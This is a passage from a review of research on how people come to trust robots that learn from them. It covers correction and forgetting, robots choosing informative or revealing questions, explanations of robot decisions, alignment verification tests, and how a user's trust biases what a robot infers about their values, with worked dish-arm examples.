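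Tarakli's experiment is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one, because each group had only about 36 people. With groups that size, comparing the teachers with the people who had heard nothing would detect a gap as large as the one in the face-detection experiment only about half the time.

Watching a robot learn may not be enough to build trust. In Tarakli's experiment, people who watched the robot being taught felt they knew more about it than people who had seen nothing, but they trusted it no more. In *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022) planned to compare care robots that learn in view of the user with one that downloads a finished skill. They predicted that people would trust the visible learners more because they would understand them better.

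### Why the answers differ

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have to correct them. Participants could confirm a correct image in a moment, but correcting a wrong one took work. People in the comparison group also had to notice each error in order to mark it, so if this explanation is right, correcting an error must make it more memorable than just noticing it. This would fit with Tarakli's result, since those teachers only marked choices as right or wrong and their trust did not suffer. It would also mean that an owner who teaches a dish arm by grabbing it in mid-movement and pushing it down could lose trust in it, because every lesson would be a correction.

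Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest that giving feedback was a nuisance. The people who gave it had to redraw boxes and sit through two 45-second pauses while the system supposedly updated itself. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the one about memory, because the same people made the corrections and bore the inconvenience.

The results fit poorly with a third possible explanation, that people lost trust because they could not see any progress. People clearly noticed whether the face detector had improved or got worse, and the three patterns of accuracy accounted for about 40% of the variation in how much they thought it had changed. Yet at the end they did not trust the improving system detectably more than the deteriorating one.

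This last result bears on whether people discount old experience when they judge a machine that learns. Everyone had seen 72 correct images and 18 wrong ones, in different orders. A Beta model without discounting predicts the same final trust for every order, while a model that discounts the past predicts more trust in the system that finished at 90%. The result favors the model without discounting, but only weakly, because the researchers measured trust once, with three questions, and may have missed a difference.

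How much a system improves may matter more for trust than whether people can see it improving. Chi and Malle's robot became almost flawless, whereas even the best version of the face detector got three of its last 30 images wrong. People who are still correcting a system's mistakes after several minutes of teaching have some reason to doubt that the lessons are working.

People may also need to believe that they caused the progress. Chi and Malle's teachers believed this. In the face-detection experiment, people whose system improved were more convinced that it had used their corrections properly than people whose system stayed the same, by about 0.7 standard deviations. But they were not detectably more convinced than people whose system got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people corrected the deteriorating system most in its last round, so they remembered giving a lot of feedback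 and assumed the system had used it. People's belief that they have taught a machine something is therefore a poor guide to whether it has learned.

Tarakli also measured how strongly people felt that the robot was their own. People who felt this more strongly trusted the robot more, and the feeling accounted for 11% of the variation in trust in its ability. But teaching did not produce the feeling, which averaged about 1.5 out of 7 in every group, including the one that had heard nothing about the training. Tarakli's explanation is that the teachers had no personal stake in the task and no real decisions to make, since what counts as a circle doesn't depend on the teacher. If so, teaching a robot one's own preferences might have more effect, because only the owner can say how high the robot should carry a plate, but none of the three experiments tested this.

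Involvement in a robot's learning may also affect people's reliance on it differently from their trust in it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could correct its errors. A user might reasonably trust a dish-handling robot arm less after correcting it twenty times and still use it more, because they know they can step in.

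### When a taught robot fails

The results are more consistent when researchers vary the robot's performance instead of the person's role. Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay (2021) had people teach a robot three tasks using one of three teaching methods, and fixed in advance whether the robot would succeed or fail. Teachers whose robot failed trusted it less and also lost confidence in their own teaching. They were blaming themselves for a failure they had not caused, much as Chi and Malle's teachers had taken credit for a success.

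Gietl (2025), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, found a similar link between a robot's results and its teacher's self-confidence. In virtual reality, 24 people taught a humanoid robot to pick up objects and put them in the right place. Gietl varied the robot's initial skill and how many demonstrations it needed. Fast learners generally made a better impression than slow ones, while initial skill had only indirect effects. But people's motivation to continue and their confidence in their own teaching ability depended on whether the robot succeeded, however fast it learned. That last finding came from an exploratory analysis added after the main ones. Participants gave ratings for likeability, intelligence and safety, among other things, but not for trust itself.

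A discouraged teacher may stop giving lessons. They may also come to distrust the robot, because people's trust in a machine depends partly on who taught it. In *Human or Agent*, Bliek, Cansev and Beckerle (2026) asked people to rate programs that had learned the video game *Seaquest* from human players of varying skill or without any human data. People trusted the programs that had learned from expert players more than the others. They also tended to trust videos of beginners playing, despite the beginners' lower scores, although this difference was not always statistically significant. In a second experiment, a physical robot moved a loop along a bent wire. The source of its training data affected trust, while ratings of its performance depended mainly on the training approach. The raters had not taught any of these machines, but if an expert's data makes a robot seem more trustworthy,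 owners who think they teach badly have a reason to distrust the robots they have taught.

*Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots' Errors on Human Teachers' Trust* (Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) tested whether teachers forgive a small error by a robot that has clearly been improving. First, 173 people rated how serious various errors in preparing food would be. Another 138 people then remotely taught a robot their own food preferences. The robot improved over several rounds of practice and finished with no error, a small one or a big one. Even the small error reduced trust significantly, and the big one reduced it more. People did see the robot more favourably as it got better at the task, according to Aliasghari (2021) in *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, but its improvement did not prevent a late mistake from reducing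 trust.

This experiment is the closest of these to value learning, because the robot was learning what each person wanted. If a robot adds salt for someone who has taught it not to, it may have fumbled or misunderstood. A misunderstanding is more worrying because it will affect other dishes. The experiment had no comparison group of people who only watched, so it doesn't show whether teachers are less forgiving than observers.

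The error may have damaged trust more because Aliasghari and colleagues placed it at the end, where no later success could make up for it. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Successes after a failure restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology, and a success immediately after a failure had the same effect as a success with no failure before it. These people were only watching, but the result suggests that a teacher who sees a robot make a mistake during practice and then succeed several times will recover much of the lost trust.

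Early failures may be easier to bear for another reason. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite evidence that the first failure usually costs the most trust and later ones cost less. They also cite a study of professional dancers who worked with an unpredictable robot and came to trust it as they learned to anticipate its quirks. A teacher whose robot starts out clumsy loses the most trust at the start, when they have the least reason to expect success, and then has the rest of the training to learn the robot's habits.

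### When a robot forgets its lessons

Most of these experiments either faked the robot's learning or had it learn something very simple in a single session. Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, had 60 students teach a real robot that did learn. At each of five sessions, spread over 25 days on average, a student taught the robot five household objects by showing them to its camera and typing their names. The student then asked the robot to find objects on the table, and it pointed to its choices.

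Ayub and colleagues compared three learning methods, each with 20 students. The first trained a neural network only on the objects from the current session, so it tended to overwrite what it had learned before, a common problem in machine learning called catastrophic forgetting. The second stored a separate summary of each object, so new lessons did not overwrite earlier ones. The third kept all the images and retrained on them at every session.

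Trust in the forgetful robot fell steeply.

| Session | Objects taught so far | Objects found correctly | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 50% | 2.52 |
| 2 | 10 | about 30% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 15 | about 25% | 1.66 |
| 4 | 20 | about 25% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 25 | about 25% | 1.51 |

Trust fell by about 1.2 standard deviations from the first session to the last, far more than the effect of giving feedback in the face-detection experiment. Effort does not explain the fall, since students rated their workload at about 27 out of 100, with no significant difference between sessions or methods.

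The comparison between robots is less clear than this fall within one group. In the first session, the robot with separate summaries and the forgetful robot both found about half the objects, and neither had any earlier lessons to forget. Yet average trust was already 3.07 among students teaching the robot with separate summaries and 2.52 among those teaching the forgetful one, so something other than forgetting must have contributed to the gap between the groups.

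The robot with separate summaries remembered what it was taught, but students' trust in it did not grow. It found about half the objects in every session, so if the students' tests were representative, it knew two or three objects after the first session and twelve or thirteen after the last. Trust was significantly lower in the fourth session, at 2.63, than in the first. The students seem to have judged the robot by how often it was wrong and given it no credit for how much it had learned.

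Students' trust in the robot that retrained on everything did not change significantly, even though its accuracy fell from about 60% to about 45%. This is only weak evidence that trust was stable, because the statistical test treated a student's ratings from different sessions as if they came from different people, which usually makes changes harder to detect.

Some students with the forgetful robot hardly noticed the problem. In later sessions they tested it mostly on new objects, and it appeared to them about as accurate as the robot that remembered. An owner who checks only the latest lesson can therefore overtrust a robot that has forgotten earlier ones, and may find out only when they need an old skill.

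A robot that learns reward weights can seem to forget even when it has lost no data. Suppose a robot arm that stacks dishes has learned a tidy user's weights, which penalize a plate's distance from the stack more than its height. The arm carries a plate too high, the user pushes it down, and the arm overcorrects by swapping the two weights. When the way is clear, it still carries plates low and puts them on the stack. But when a jug blocks the low path, it now leaves the plate to one side instead of lifting it over the jug, as it would have before. To the user, the arm seems to have forgotten that plates belong on the stack, because of a correction that was only about height.

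### Designing for the teacher

Asking people to teach a robot does not reliably make them trust it, so designers should ask for teaching because the robot needs the information. They can also limit how much of that teaching involves correcting errors. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest learning from people's ordinary use of a system instead of asking them to fix its errors. However, a dish arm that learned this way would have to infer more from what its owner leaves uncorrected, and it could easily mistake silence for approval.

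Designers should make a robot's learning progress visible, mainly because this helps people judge the robot and keeps them teaching. Ayub and colleagues suggest that a robot could display how many times the user has taught it each object and how many examples it needs to perform acceptably. Students in their experiment showed each object only four or five times, which may have been too few for the methods that retrained a neural network. A robot should also test itself on old lessons and show the results, because some users will not test it themselves.

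How confident and proficient a robot seems must match what it can do. In an online experiment with 167 people, Aliasghari found that changing where a trainee robot looked, how fast its arm moved and how it paused could affect both impressions. A designer could use these cues to help a teacher see that a robot is unsure, but they could also make a poor learner look like a good one, and its teacher would then stop teaching too soon.

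Preventing forgetting is the change with the strongest evidence, and it need not make learning slow. By the fifth session, the robot that retrained on everything took 20 to 30 seconds to learn new objects, while the one that stored separate summaries took less than a second and was about as accurate. For a robot that learns preferences, the equivalent precaution is to check, before adopting new weights, whether they would change behaviour the user has already approved.

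Teachers also need to know which failures are not their fault. If a plate slips because the gripper pads are worn, the arm should report a problem with its grip so that the owner does not think they demonstrated the movement badly. Hedlund and colleagues found that teachers lose confidence after a failure they could not have prevented, which makes this advice plausible, although their experiment did not test such a message.

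Telling teachers that they are never responsible for the robot's failures would be wrong. The two methods designed to remember old objects were more than 90% accurate on standard datasets or when researchers taught the robot, but only about 45% to 60% accurate when the students did. Some of that gap must come from how people teach. A useful message would show whether the gripper slipped or the robot had seen the cup from only one side, and in the second case it would include a request for another view.

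After a failure, a robot often does best to correct the fault and try again while the teacher is still there. Naderi and colleagues found that their more pessimistic participants cared more about seeing a fault corrected than about hearing an apology, while optimistic ones accepted a single error as normal. Participants were less willing to give the robot another chance after a second error, so Naderi and colleagues suggest that repeated errors should automatically make the robot ask for confirmation or switch to a safer way of working. A robot arm stacking dishes, for example, could stop above the stack after misplacing two plates and wait for the owner to approve the position before letting go.

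## Choosing questions and showing what the robot has learned

A robot arm that stops to ask for approval interrupts its owner, so its designers have to decide which questions are worth asking. People take a robot's questions as a sign of what it doesn't yet know, so choosing questions only by how much the robot will learn from the answers can leave the owner badly mistaken about its progress.

### Picking the most informative question

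Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had robots choose the question with the highest expected information gain. This is the amount by which a robot can expect the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's reward weights, and it equals

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The subtracted term is the user's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights the robot still considers possible. A question scores well if the robot cannot predict the answer but the user can give it with confidence.

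This example returns to the dish arm, with even odds between a tidy user, who minds distance from the stack more, and a cautious user, who minds height more. β is still 10. The last column of the table gives each question's score under volume removal, an older method that chooses the question expected to eliminate the largest share of the possible weights. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, so it is highest when the robot considers all answers equally likely.

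| Movements the arm shows | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low, both onto the stack | 0.13 | 0.12 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |
| High onto the stack, or low and left beside it | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| At height 1 onto the stack, or slid along the table and left at distance 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| The same movement twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

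Volume removal gives the best question in the table the same score as a question that shows the same movement twice. In both cases the robot expects each answer half the time, and the score doesn't depend on why. For the best question, the robot expects an even split because it doesn't know which kind of user it has. A tidy user would choose the stack 88% of the time and a cautious user only 12%. When the movements are identical, the split is even because the user can only guess.

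Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible volume removal score. The method had worked in earlier studies because the search for the best question usually stopped at a different one that happened to be useful. Even then, it tended to produce questions that were hard to answer. A robot that knows only that its user wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, because that splits the range in half. Few people could see the difference, so the answer would be close to a guess.

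In simulations of four tasks, robots that used information gain learned faster than robots that used volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on people, 15 in two of the simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced which question. People found the information gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

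The robot chooses one question at a time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, leaving aside sampling errors, this method gathers at least 63% as much information as the best possible sequence of the same length. A more serious limitation is that the robot calculates how easy a question is from a model of how people choose. If the model wrongly assumes that people notice small differences, the robot will ask hard questions that it rates as easy.

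### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues decide when the robot should stop asking questions by subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain. The robot stops once the penalty exceeds the information gain for every remaining question. They prove that planning further ahead would not change this decision, because later questions add less information on average as the robot learns.

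The best question in the table has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. If the user answers as a tidy person would, the probability of the tidy weights rises to 88%, and the expected gain from another question of the same kind is 0.21 bits. A second answer in the same direction raises the probability to 98% and lowers the expected gain from the next question to 0.04 bits. If the dish arm asks only when the expected gain is above 0.1 bits, it stops after two answers that agree. It continues if they conflict, because the odds are then even again.

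The cost is hard to set because there is no natural way to convert a minute of the owner's time into bits. It should also include any trust the owner loses by giving feedback. Bıyık and colleagues tested their rule only in simulation, setting the cost with 100 simulated users and trying it on 100 others.

With this stopping rule, the owner also can't tell whether the arm stopped asking because it has learned what they want or because it has run out of questions it can express with its features.

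### What users learn from the questions

By 2021, information gain was the standard baseline for new methods. Habibian and colleagues argued that it ignores what the robot's questions teach the person about the robot. In their example, a robot arm has already learned to stack plates but does not know how high to carry them. Its most informative question compares a movement that stays low and reaches the stack with one that stays high and leaves the plate somewhere else. The answer helps the arm learn the right height, but the owner sees a plate miss the stack and concludes that the arm still doesn't know where plates go.

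To prevent this, Habibian and colleagues have the robot keep track of two beliefs. One is its own belief about the user's reward weights. The other is an estimate of what the user thinks the robot has learned. They write z for what it has actually learned, summarised as the average and spread of each feature in the movements it would now choose. Their model assumes that users expect questions to resemble the robot's learned behaviour:

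P(question, given z) ∝ exp(−‖(average and spread in the question) − z‖²)

For the dish arm, z is still a stacking distance of 0 with no spread and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. Suppose the arm's question shows one carry at a height of 0.2 and another at 0.8, both ending on the stack. Their averages and spreads match z exactly, so the user should conclude that only the height is unsettled. If the high carry instead ends half a unit from the stack, the average distance and its spread both become 0.25. The model predicts that the user will then think it more likely that the arm is confused about stacking.

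A question can also reveal a lot to the user and teach the robot nothing. The arm could show one carry that starts low and ends high and another that does the reverse. The user would see that it is unsure about height, but both movements have the same average height, so either answer would leave the arm as uncertain as before. Habibian and colleagues therefore combine the two aims and choose the question that maximises

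information gain + λ × (probability the user gives to the correct z)

The robot considers only what it will learn if λ is 0, and only what the user will learn if λ is very large. The suggested value is 1. Information gain shrinks towards zero as the robot learns, so even if λ stays the same, the robot starts by asking questions mainly to learn and ends by asking them mainly to show the user what it has learned.

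### Evidence that revealing questions help

Habibian and colleagues simulated 100 users who each answered 20 questions from a robot arm or an automated car. The simulated users learned no more about the robot's learning from purely informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned about as slowly from purely revealing questions as from random ones. The combined method did well on both measures. But the simulated users interpreted questions with the same model the robot used to choose them, so the simulation doesn't show that real people interpret questions this way.

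An online survey of 50 people provides some evidence that people can tell what a robot is unsure about from the questions it asks. The participants watched videos in which a robot arm asked revealing questions about three preferences: its height, its distance from a ball, and whether it should finish above a bowl. They correctly judged which preferences the robot was unsure about, whether there were one or two. In a follow-up with 50 people, it made no detectable difference whether each question covered all the preferences or just one.

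Habibian and colleagues then ran two in-person studies with only ten people in each. In the first, participants taught a real arm three tasks by answering eight questions per task, once with a purely informative robot and once with the combined method. They rated the combined method's questions as easier, more revealing and better focused (p < .01 for each), but showed no detectable preference for either robot's final behaviour. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the analysis appears to treat about 80 ratings from ten people as independent.

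The second study tested whether revealing questions help people in practice. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the arm from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions from the informative robot, people were unsure whether it had learned any of their three preferences, even though it had learned two. When the robot used the combined method, people correctly identified the preference it hadn't learned.

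In the other task, people taught the arm to stack dishes. They could stop answering and deploy it after any question, up to twelve. The arm typically learned their preferences within two to four questions. Users of the informative robot answered all twelve without choosing to deploy it, while users of the combined method deployed it after about six.

Those who kept answering did not rely on a robot that was ready, which looks like undertrust. Habibian and colleagues say their method encourages people to trust learning robots, but they gave no trust questionnaire, so the result is about reliance. Ten people deployed a competent robot sooner in the dish task, but the arm always learned in the end, so the task did not test whether the same questions would stop them from deploying an incompetent robot, which is the more dangerous error. The task with the missing cup is more reassuring on this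 point, although its participants only rated what the robot had learned and did not decide whether to use it.

The researchers also did not test whether the robot needs special questions to show what it has learned. After each answer, it could instead perform the movement it now considers best and let the user judge. This would take extra time, and one movement would not show how sure the robot was, but the robot could then ask the most informative questions.

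Some participants did not know which preference to judge when the options differed in two ways at once, for example when one had the right height and the other reached the stack. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to choose according to the preference that mattered more to them. The researchers now suspect that questions meant to inform the robot should vary one preference at a time, while questions meant to inform the user can vary several.

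### Making proposals and giving reasons

Sanneman and Shah use the term transparent value alignment for showing people what a robot believes about their objectives while it is still learning. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea by having robots state their reasons. The robots propose whatever seems best under their current estimate of the user's values. If that estimate is wrong, the user can see the error in the proposal and correct it. Yuan, Gao and colleagues chose this method over information gain because, they argue, the most informative proposal is usually the one the robot is least sure about, so making it gives the user a poor impression of the robot and a false picture of its values.

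Yuan and colleagues tested this in a computer game in which three robot scouts looked for a safe path across an unknown map. The player was their commander but could not control them directly. Each player received a set of weights for four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The scouts had to infer these weights. In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the player accepted or rejected it. The researchers compared three groups of 45 students. One saw only the proposals, another also saw a sentence on the main benefit of each, and the third saw a full explanation of each proposal's benefits and drawbacks and of how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

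They measured alignment by comparing rankings of the four goals with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the scouts' ranking and the player's true ranking, τ was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals tie, the scouts put 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order. All three groups used the same learning algorithm, so the scouts must have learned more because players who understood the proposals gave better feedback. The difference appeared within the first quarter of the game.

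Players also estimated the weights the scouts were using every two rounds. Those who saw only the scouts' proposals were no better at this by the end than at the start. Players with full explanations did better than both other groups from the halfway point on.

Full explanations improved the players' understanding more than brief ones did, but they did not make the scouts learn detectably better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that accepting or rejecting three proposals gives a player only eight possible replies per round, too few to make use of the better understanding. Games with full explanations also took longer, about 32 minutes compared with 22 for brief ones. Brief explanations therefore seem better if the aim is only to collect good feedback, but full ones are more useful to someone who has to decide whether to let the robots work alone.

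Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers measured it by asking players how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts were to cause harm. They suggest trust may not have differed because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so players had little reason to doubt them with or without explanations. Better alignment in both directions therefore does not always lead to higher trust, and a designer who judged the explanations by trust ratings would have discarded a method that worked. One weakness of the results is that the researchers excluded 13 players as statistical outliers after removing others who had failed attention checks.

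### Raising trust and predicting failure

Researchers often hope that explanations will make trust more accurate. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, describe the theory that people trust a robot more accurately when they better understand how it makes decisions. They also cite studies in which explanations helped to maintain trust in systems that were not fully reliable. Maintaining trust is different from making it more accurate, and it is harmful if people already trust the system too much.

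Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, measured trust and understanding separately. Their robot had learned from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a force-sensing glove, how to open medicine bottles with safety caps. It combined a planner and a touch model. The planner had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasping, pushing and twisting, open a bottle. The touch model predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

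The researchers showed 150 people, in five groups of 30, one video of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to open the same bottle. Some groups also saw a live display of the planned steps, the forces on the gripper, or both. After each video, another group read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without a display and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options. *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives the average for each group.

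| What people saw besides the video | Trust (0 to 100) | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48% |
| Written summary afterwards | 70.1 | 59% |
| Live display of forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Live display of planned steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Both live displays | 82.6 | 64% |

The live display of planned steps raised trust significantly, with or without the forces, while the display of forces alone did not. But the robot opened significantly more bottles with both the planner and the touch model than with either one alone, and on the bottle with the hardest lock, the touch model did better than the planner. The component whose explanation builds the most trust therefore may not be the one that contributes most to success on a difficult task. A person who sees the planned steps appear in a sensible order may be reassured even when the robot is about to fail because it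 has misjudged the force.

Prediction and trust differed most clearly among people who read the written summary. They predicted the robot's actions significantly better than people who saw only the videos, but trusted it no more. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, assuming that people trust a robot more when they can predict it. Their data count against this assumption, and so does common sense, since people can confidently predict that a robot will drop a plate without trusting it to carry one.

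The experiment also does not show that the extra trust was justified. All five groups judged the same robot, and the displays did not make it better at opening bottles. The live display of planned steps raised trust by about ten points, but whether this made people's trust more accurate depends on how often the robot succeeds, which they were not asked to estimate. They predicted the robot's next action but not whether the attempt would work, which matters more when deciding whether to rely on the robot.

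The same problem affects the gaze and pauses that Aliasghari tested as signs of a trainee robot's confidence. These cues don't need a screen, but they help people calibrate their trust only if the designer ties them to the robot's actual uncertainty. Even then, people may notice the robot hesitating without knowing which part of the task is causing it.

In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring whether people could foresee failure. They asked 48 people to teach a robot arm to set a table and mix potting soil by guiding it through each skill once. All the participants could replay the skills on the real robot. Some also wore an augmented reality headset that showed an animated copy of the robot performing the skill in the room. It could show a skill applied to up to four objects at once, so a teacher could see whether a scoop taught on the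 sand bin would also work on the lime. Others received written feedback from ChatGPT-4o on how they had divided the task into skills and how well they had demonstrated each one. A final group had both.

Robots taught with both the headset and written feedback completed 56% of their tasks on average, compared with 32% with the headset alone, 31% with written feedback alone and 19% with neither. The tasks included new recipes and new arrangements of the objects. People with both kinds of help also spent longer teaching than people with the headset alone or with neither. Feedback on the demonstrations did not seem to help, partly because the model sometimes misidentified objects. Moorman and colleagues therefore left it out of the system they recommend. However, the most successful group had used it, so they have not tested the recommended system by itself. Much stronger models are now available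 and might give better feedback on demonstrations.

People also rated how well they expected their robot to do, and the researchers ran each task to check. The ratings matched the results better among people with both kinds of help than among people with neither. This held for all tasks taken together and for the new tasks and arrangements, but not for the tasks people had practised.

That result may have a simpler cause than better calibration. If everyone had expected their robot to complete 60% of its tasks, whatever they had seen, the prediction would have missed the group average by 4 percentage points for people with both kinds of help and by 41 points for people with neither. The researchers could have tested this by checking whether people within each group could tell which tasks their robot would fail. The animation also assumed that every grasp succeeded, so it could show a teacher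 that the arm was heading for the wrong bin, but not that it was about to drop the scoop.

The evidence on trust is weaker still. People who used the headset or the written feedback more tended to report more trust, while those who replayed skills on the real robot more often tended to report less. These correlations were small, between 0.14 and 0.18 in absolute value, and the study did not assign people to use the tools more or less. People whose robots kept failing may have replayed skills more often to find the fault. Even if replay did lower trust, this might have been an improvement, because a real robot can drop things and the animated one could not.

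To help users predict failure, a display has to show situations in which the robot might fail. For the dish arm's weights, that means showing what the arm plans to do when a jug blocks the way. For problems with the grip, a record of recent slips would be more useful than any animation of the plan.

### Testing a robot before it works alone

Choosing revealing situations is also the main problem in designing a test. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to build a "driver's test" for values, a short set of questions that any robot should pass if it shares the user's values and fail if it does not. The test marks the robot's answers against the user's preferences. It doesn't need to find the robot's exact weights, since many different weights produce the same behaviour.

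The dish example needs only two questions. A tidy user prefers the low carry onto the stack to the high carry onto the stack, and prefers the high carry onto the stack to leaving the plate half a unit to one side. A robot with weights w1 on distance and w2 on height agrees with the user on both questions if

−0.6·w2 > 0 and −0.5·w1 + 0.6·w2 > 0

A robot with the tidy weights of −0.8 and −0.6 passes, and so does one with weights of −0.9 and −0.4, because it ranks the three movements in the same order. A robot with the cautious weights passes on height but fails on the choice between the high carry and the plate left to one side. The test doesn't need a question comparing the low carry onto the stack with the plate left to one side, because the answer follows from the other two answers. Brown and colleagues remove redundant questions like this one automatically, which keeps their tests short.

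A test can also allow for small differences. Brown and colleagues call a robot ε-aligned if its behaviour never gives the user a reward more than ε below that of the best behaviour available. When the jug blocks the way, an arm with cautious weights leaves the plate to one side, which gives a tidy user only 0.04 less reward than the best behaviour would. An arm with tidy weights carries the plate high, which gives a cautious user 0.18 less. With a tolerance of 0.05, the tidy user could accept the arm with cautious weights, but the cautious user could not accept the arm with tidy weights.

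People usually can't write down their reward weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's answers to comparisons. They first tried this in a driving simulation with simulated users. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the user's 100 answered comparisons. Collecting more than about 50 answers brought little improvement. In a pilot study with answers from real people, the resulting test was 72% accurate. An owner could use a test like that as one piece of evidence, but should not rely on it alone when deciding whether to trust a robot.

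The mathematical guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that the user and the robot score behaviour with the same features and that the robot always acts to maximise its own reward function. Brown and colleagues argue that a neural network could supply the features, and that a test may still be useful if the features only roughly match. But if the features don't include how much noise the robot makes, the test cannot detect that its arm clatters.

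Many robots have no reward function that a tester can query, so the tester can only put the robot in a situation and see what it does. Exact verification is then impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time. One practical method tests the robot in critical states, where the best action is much better than the average one. For a car, that might be when a pedestrian steps into the road. In simulations by Brown and colleagues, this method produced many redundant tests and needed careful tuning. Another method, which chose sequences of situations by how much they would reveal about the weights, was more accurate with fewer tests.

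These tests don't check whether the robot can act on its preferences. An arm can pass every comparison and still drop plates, so its owner also needs evidence from testing its grip on the kinds of plate it will handle. Testers should also keep some of the user's answers out of training. A robot tested on the same answers it learned from may pass even if some of them were mistakes or guesses.

A robot that keeps learning can fail a test it once passed. The question about the high carry and the plate left to one side would have detected the change in the arm that swapped its two weights after a single correction. Because the robot answers the questions, software could repeat the test after every update without disturbing the owner, as long as the owner's preferences had not changed.

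## Reading feedback that depends on trust

A robot that learns reward weights treats whatever its user does as evidence of what the user wants. But two users who want the same thing can respond differently to the same behaviour because one of them trusts the robot more. A trusting user may let a robot arm carry a plate too high because they assume it has a reason. If the robot treats this as approval, it learns the wrong weight for height.

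### When users accept advice

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, give a trust-behaviour model for a robot that offers advice. As in their earlier search task, the robot recommends either sending in an armoured vehicle, which takes time, or going in without it, which is faster but dangerous if there is a threat inside. The person makes the final choice, with probabilities

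P(accept) = t + (1 − t)·q

P(reject) = (1 − t)·(1 − q)

Here t is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that they would have chosen the recommended action on their own. In effect, the person follows the recommendation automatically with probability t and otherwise decides for themselves, and they can reject it only in the second case.

The person's values enter the model through q:

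q = exp(κ·R(recommended)) / (exp(κ·R(recommended)) + exp(κ·R(other)))

R is the reward the person expects from an action, given their own weights on health and time, and κ plays the same role as β did for the dish arm. In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, an injury and a delay each carry a 10-point penalty before weighting, the two weights add up to 1, and κ is 1. If a site has a 70% chance of containing a threat, a person deciding unaided would choose the vehicle about 90% of the time if their weight on health is 0.72, but only about 10% of the time if it is 0.46.

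The robot uses these probabilities in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It multiplies the probability of each possible health weight w by t + (1 − t)·q(w) when the person accepts its advice, and by (1 − t)·(1 − q(w)) when the person rejects it. The robot then rescales the results to add up to 1. The outcome also depends on the prior, which *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) varied between two experiments.

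This example uses made-up numbers, not Bhat and colleagues' data. The robot recommends the vehicle and considers two hypotheses about the user. Under hypothesis A, the user is health-minded and q is 0.9. Under hypothesis B, the user is in a hurry and q is 0.1.

| Trust | Chance of accepting under A | Chance of accepting under B | An acceptance favours A by | A rejection favours B by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
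| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 2.5 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.09 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The more the user trusts the robot, the less the robot learns about the user's values from an acceptance. A rejection is equally strong evidence at every trust level t below 1, because the factor (1 − t) appears under both hypotheses and cancels. At a trust level of 0.9, it takes about 26 acceptances to outweigh one rejection.

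### What happens when the robot misjudges trust

Suppose the user accepts ten recommendations in a row. If their trust is 0.9, these acceptances favour A by only 2.3 to 1, because a hurried user with that much trust would also have accepted most of the recommendations. A robot that assumes the user's trust is 0.3 would calculate odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour of A.

More data would not correct this mistake. A hurried user with a trust of 0.9 rejects 9% of the recommendations. The robot that assumes a trust of 0.3 expects a health-minded user to reject 7% and a hurried one to reject 63%, so it grows more certain that this user is health-minded. Overestimating trust can cause the opposite error. A health-minded user with a trust of 0.3 rejects 7% of the recommendations, but a robot that assumes 0.9 expects a health-minded user to reject 1% and a hurried one to reject 9%, so it concludes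 that the user is in a hurry.

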